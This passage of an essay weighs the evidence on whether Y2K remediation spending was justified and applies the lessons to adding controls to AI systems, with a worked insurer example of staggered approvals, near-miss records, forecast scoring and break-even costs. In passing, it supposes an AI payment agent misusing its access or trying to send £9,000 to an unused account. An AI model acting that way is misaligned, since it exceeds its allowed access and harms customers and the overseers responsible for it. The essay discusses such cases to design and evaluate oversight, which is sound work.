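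Managers could also get into trouble for spending too much. The official who ran British Columbia's programme recalls in Canadian Government Executive (2020) that, a month before the date change, the media reported that the province was spending less per head than any other, and a legislative committee questioned him about it. He says the same committee called him back a few weeks later to explain why he had spent so much. This complicates Quiggin's account, although it is still much better to be questioned after a success than after a failure.

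Quiggin suggests formally appointing someone to argue against the consensus. His model is the "devil's advocate", the Catholic official who used to collect evidence against candidates for sainthood. After John Paul II abolished the office in 1983, he created more saints than all the popes since the sixteenth century combined.

The incentives around AI are less one-sided. A manager who delays a popular AI tool to add an approval step may get the blame for falling behind competitors. If the tool treats some customers unfairly in ways that are hard to notice, there may be no scandal and nobody may get the blame. An official sceptic is still useful in an AI retrofit, but should question proposals to leave out controls as well as proposals to add them.

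### When fix on failure is a good policy

Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs for systems that were critical and had to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. For everything else, he recommended watchfulness and quick repairs. He reasoned that computers had always been unreliable and organisations had learned to cope. Designers gave dangerous equipment independent safeguards, such as level-crossing barriers that drop when the power fails.

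Some retailers would have had to put many systems in the critical group. Bob Hammersley, a senior IT manager at Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that the supermarket's tills and parts of its supply chain would have stopped if it had ignored the problem. He was defending his own department's work, but a supermarket that cannot take payments is clearly in trouble within hours.

The policy works best for something like the Australian bus ticket machines that printed the wrong date. Passengers noticed immediately, the mistake hurt nobody, and someone could repair it the next day. The Sheffield program's results, however, looked normal, and some of the harm was permanent by the time anyone noticed. Quiggin's test might also have put the program in the wrong group, because it didn't need to run continuously and a laboratory could have waited a day for its results, although the national effort to repair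 everything had missed it too.

A better test is how soon someone would notice a failure and whether they could undo the harm. Fixing a tool that garbles meeting summaries can safely wait until it fails, but fixing a model that wrongly rejects one valid insurance claim in 50 should not, because a wrongful rejection letter looks like any other and the customer may never complain. Leaving such a model alone would be reasonable only if somebody regularly checked a sample of its decisions, and any comparison between fixing systems in advance and fixing them after they fail should include the cost of that checking.

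### What people predicted and how much they overspent

It was easy to call the effort excessive after 1 January, so predictions made earlier deserve more weight. In July 1998, Anderson gave Cambridge's departments a rough set of probabilities:

- 5% for serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours
- 15% for significant but more limited disruption, such as local failures of utilities
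- 60% for indirect disruption from business failures abroad
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

He changed his mind as the evidence came in. On 11 December 1999 he wrote that many things might break but few would matter much, and that most of the effort spent on preparations had been wasted. He still thought a large company might fail. He noted that his warnings in 1997 and 1998 had received massive coverage, while journalists now found his reassurance boring. But when Gallup interviewed 622 American adults on 28 December, 70% still thought major problems were likely in other countries.

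Anderson was sceptical partly because of what happened after an IRA bomb in London in the early 1990s. The bomb destroyed or cut off the computer systems of hundreds of firms, some for days, but no firm was reported to have gone out of business. This cast doubt on computer salesmen's claim in the 1970s and 1980s that an average firm could not survive long without its computers.

Barton reports in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* that IDC estimated exaggeration had cost $70 billion worldwide in unnecessary repairs and contingency planning. IDC based this estimate on a survey of 10,000 organisations in 17 countries and its own statistics about computer use. The $70 billion is about 22% of the $320 billion that IDC estimated the world spent in total. If the two estimates cover the same work, even this widely quoted criticism implies that more than three-quarters of the money was not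 excessive.

Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, called IDC's reasoning flawed because it relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. He and Guenier both compared the critics to people who regret paying for fire insurance because their house didn't burn down. Guenier added that insurers, whose business is judging risks, had refused to cover Y2K losses except on near-impossible terms, and could have made a lot of money if they had been braver.

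That is good evidence that the uncertainty was real. But the comparison with insurance doesn't settle how much to spend. A householder can judge whether a premium is too high by finding out how often houses burn down, but nobody knew how often unrepaired systems would fail. Guenier himself conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much.

### What else the money bought

Part of the spending paid for new systems, which were useful regardless of the danger from the old ones. In *Value implications of investments in information technology*, Mark Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006) studied the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. American regulators had required listed companies to disclose their Y2K spending, so the researchers could compare it with market value unusually directly. Companies that spent more had a higher market value on average. The link was strongest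 in industries where computers were changing how firms did business. In those industries, higher spending was also associated with higher later earnings.

One explanation for the gains is that many companies replaced several old programs with a single modern system that could connect to customers and suppliers. Well-run companies may also have spent more and earned more, so the study cannot prove that the spending caused the gains. The study is still a good answer to the claim that companies wasted the money. It does not show that the date error was dangerous, because companies could have bought the same systems even if the error had not existed.

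Other benefits depended on whether anyone followed up on the Y2K work. In MIT News' *Y2K readiness helped NYC on 9/11*, the researcher Rae Zimmerman credits backup arrangements made for Y2K with helping New York's computer systems recover quickly after the September 2001 attacks. By contrast, a study published by the National Academies found that the US Air Force made little formal effort to use its Y2K work to improve computer security.

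Academics have also asked why governments acted so firmly. Kevin Quigley compared the American and British responses and considered how far each government was reacting to markets, public opinion and organised interests. That question is separate from whether the response was worth its cost, since a government may make the right decision in response to public pressure. *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) treats the Y2K effort as an example of the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible danger before the science is certain. It points out that the companies and governments behind the effort routinely opposed the same principle when the danger was environmental, such as global warming.

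Critics of precaution drew the opposite lesson. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* cites Y2K and terrorism to argue that officials have moved from asking what is likely to asking what is possible. Quiggin is more moderate. He would accept precaution against the worst outcomes, but not an attempt to reduce every risk to zero.

### Why a quiet outcome proves so little

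The UK Government correctly reported that it had achieved its objective of "no material disruption". But if the fault had been harmless, the government would have achieved that objective without doing anything.

The outcome alone tells us little about how large the threat was, as a calculation with invented probabilities can show. Suppose someone initially thinks the threat was equally likely to be large or small, then learns that nothing much happened.

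| Where nothing much happened | Chance of this if the threat was large | Chance of this if the threat was small | Probability that the threat was small, given the quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country that repaired its systems | 80% | 99% | 55% |
| A country that did not | 10% | 95% | 90% |

To get the last column, divide the chance of a quiet outcome under a small threat by the sum of the chances under a small and a large threat. For the country that made repairs, this is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) = 0.55. The quiet New Year raises the person's probability that the threat was small only from 50% to 55%, because good repairs and a harmless fault lead to nearly the same result. For the country without repairs, the probability rises to about 90%.

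This is why the two sides argued so much about Italy. If Italy had done nothing, having few problems in January 2000 would have been strong evidence for Quiggin's view. But Italian companies turned out to have done a good deal, which moved Italy closer to the first row and made its experience much weaker evidence.

Thousands of organisations ran tests with the clock set forward, which was another way to find out what would have happened without repairs. Most kept their results private, often on legal advice. If they had all published results as complete as Kraft's, researchers could have estimated how many systems would have failed and how many of those failures would have mattered. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and the official account of its programme was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

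### How writers on AI risk use Y2K

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite Y2K. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a blog post by a specialist in programming tools, argues that the world co-ordinated well against Y2K but not against COVID-19. The writer hopes that preventing disasters from advanced AI will go as well as Y2K did. The post suggests three reasons Y2K was manageable: the fault did not adapt to people's defences, the work had an end date, and anyone could change a computer's clock to see what would happen if nothing was done. A reader replied that the clock test must have been decisive. AI lacks all three advantages, so the post's explanation of Y2K's success is a reason to doubt that the success will be easy to repeat.

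Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, also regards Y2K as a challenge that people successfully met, but he draws a different lesson from it. He thinks talk of doomsday distracted people then, and distracts them now, from their growing dependence on systems they never see. By 1999 even people who never touched a computer relied on computers for electricity and banking, and people who refuse to use AI may soon rely on it in the same way. His argument doesn't depend on who was right about the cost, because society relied on those computers whether or not the date error would have stopped them.

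On the sceptical side, Smith (2026) compares fears about AI to Y2K in the title of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Thomas has complained that people use Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings in general, including those about climate change. He considers this completely the wrong conclusion.

Neither use of Y2K tells us much about AI. Even if consultants exaggerated the danger from lift controllers in 1998, that has no bearing on whether a particular agent will misuse its access to a payment system. Nor would today's warnings be correct just because repairs prevented a disaster in 2000. Y2K does show that people can spend an enormous sum on prevention and still not agree, 26 years later, on what it prevented.

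### Designing an AI retrofit that someone can evaluate

An organisation can avoid that outcome by planning the evaluation before it adds the controls. The most useful step is staggered adoption, which means adding a control to some parts of the organisation before others and comparing the two groups in the meantime.

Suppose an insurer has 40 offices, each with an AI agent that settles small claims. The insurer wants employees to approve the agent's payments but does not know whether this will prevent enough mistakes to justify their time. It first gives every office a limit on payments and a working way to stop the agent, because operating without them would be too dangerous. It then picks 20 offices at random to start approvals in January, while the others wait until July. Each month, reviewers check a random sample of claims from all 40 offices in the same way. Without that sample, the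 offices with approvals might seem to have more mistakes because more people were looking for them.

| Offices | Wrong payments per 1,000 claims, October to December | Wrong payments per 1,000 claims, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from January | 10 | 6 |
| Approvals from July | 10 | 13 |

If the insurer had introduced approvals everywhere at once, it would have seen mistakes fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 claims and concluded that the approvals prevented four. But mistakes rose by three per 1,000 in the offices that were still waiting, perhaps because the provider had released a new version of the model, so the approvals prevented about seven. If the model had improved instead, the insurer could have seen the improvement in the waiting offices too and avoided crediting it to the approvals.

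The samples have to be large enough. With only 1,000 claims from each group, a difference between 6 and 13 could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, 10,000 claims from each would give about 60 and 130, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

Six months of data from 40 offices will reveal little about a fraud that happens once in 20 years. To learn about such rare events, the insurer can record near misses, in which a control or luck prevented harm. If an employee stops the agent from sending £9,000 to an account that no customer has used, the record should include the amount, what the agent was trying to do and which other safeguard might have stopped the payment. A second person should review some of these records, because an employee who wants to keep the approvals may count every correction as a disaster averted. The insurer should also count the correct payments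 that approvals delayed.

Near misses need a definition, and organisations should be required to report them. The American reporting system in January 2000 had a space for remarks about minor incidents. GAO found that some organisations gave detailed remarks while others left the space empty, so nobody could use the remarks to compare organisations.

The insurer should also ask for forecasts before it starts. The agent's owner, the vendor and an official sceptic could each write down the chance of a loss above £100,000 by June, in offices with approvals and in offices without them. Afterwards, the insurer can score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there was such a loss and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no such loss, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 60% scores 0.36. One good score may be luck,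 but after 30 or so forecasts the insurer would have a fair idea of whose warnings to take seriously.

Lawyers may object to a written estimate of a 5% chance of a large loss, because a customer could use it to argue in court that the insurer knew of the risk and accepted it. Quiggin thought this kind of legal exposure made managers repair everything. But the same record would show that the insurer had considered the risk and run a proper trial, which is easier to defend than having no record.

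### Working out the break-even point

The insurer still has to decide how much prevention is worth buying. It may have no idea how likely a serious failure is, but it can work out how likely one would have to be for a control to pay for itself:

failures the control must prevent each year = yearly cost of the control ÷ loss from one failure

Suppose that logs, tighter limits and a tested way to stop the system cost £6,000 a year for each AI integration, and that the insurer thinks a serious failure of an agent that can make payments would cost £1.5 million. To break even, the controls must prevent 6,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 0.004 failures a year, or one every 250 years. If they would stop only three-quarters of such failures, they are worth buying when at least one would otherwise happen every 188 years or so. Few people who had seen the agent's near misses would expect a longer gap between failures.

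A failure in a tool that summarises staff meetings might cost £5,000 in wasted time. The same controls would have to prevent 1.2 failures a year to justify their cost, so the insurer should probably leave the tool alone and fix it if it fails. But if the legal department uses the tool, and a leaked summary could cost £300,000, the controls would need to prevent only one leak every 50 years. The insurer could add them for the legal department only.
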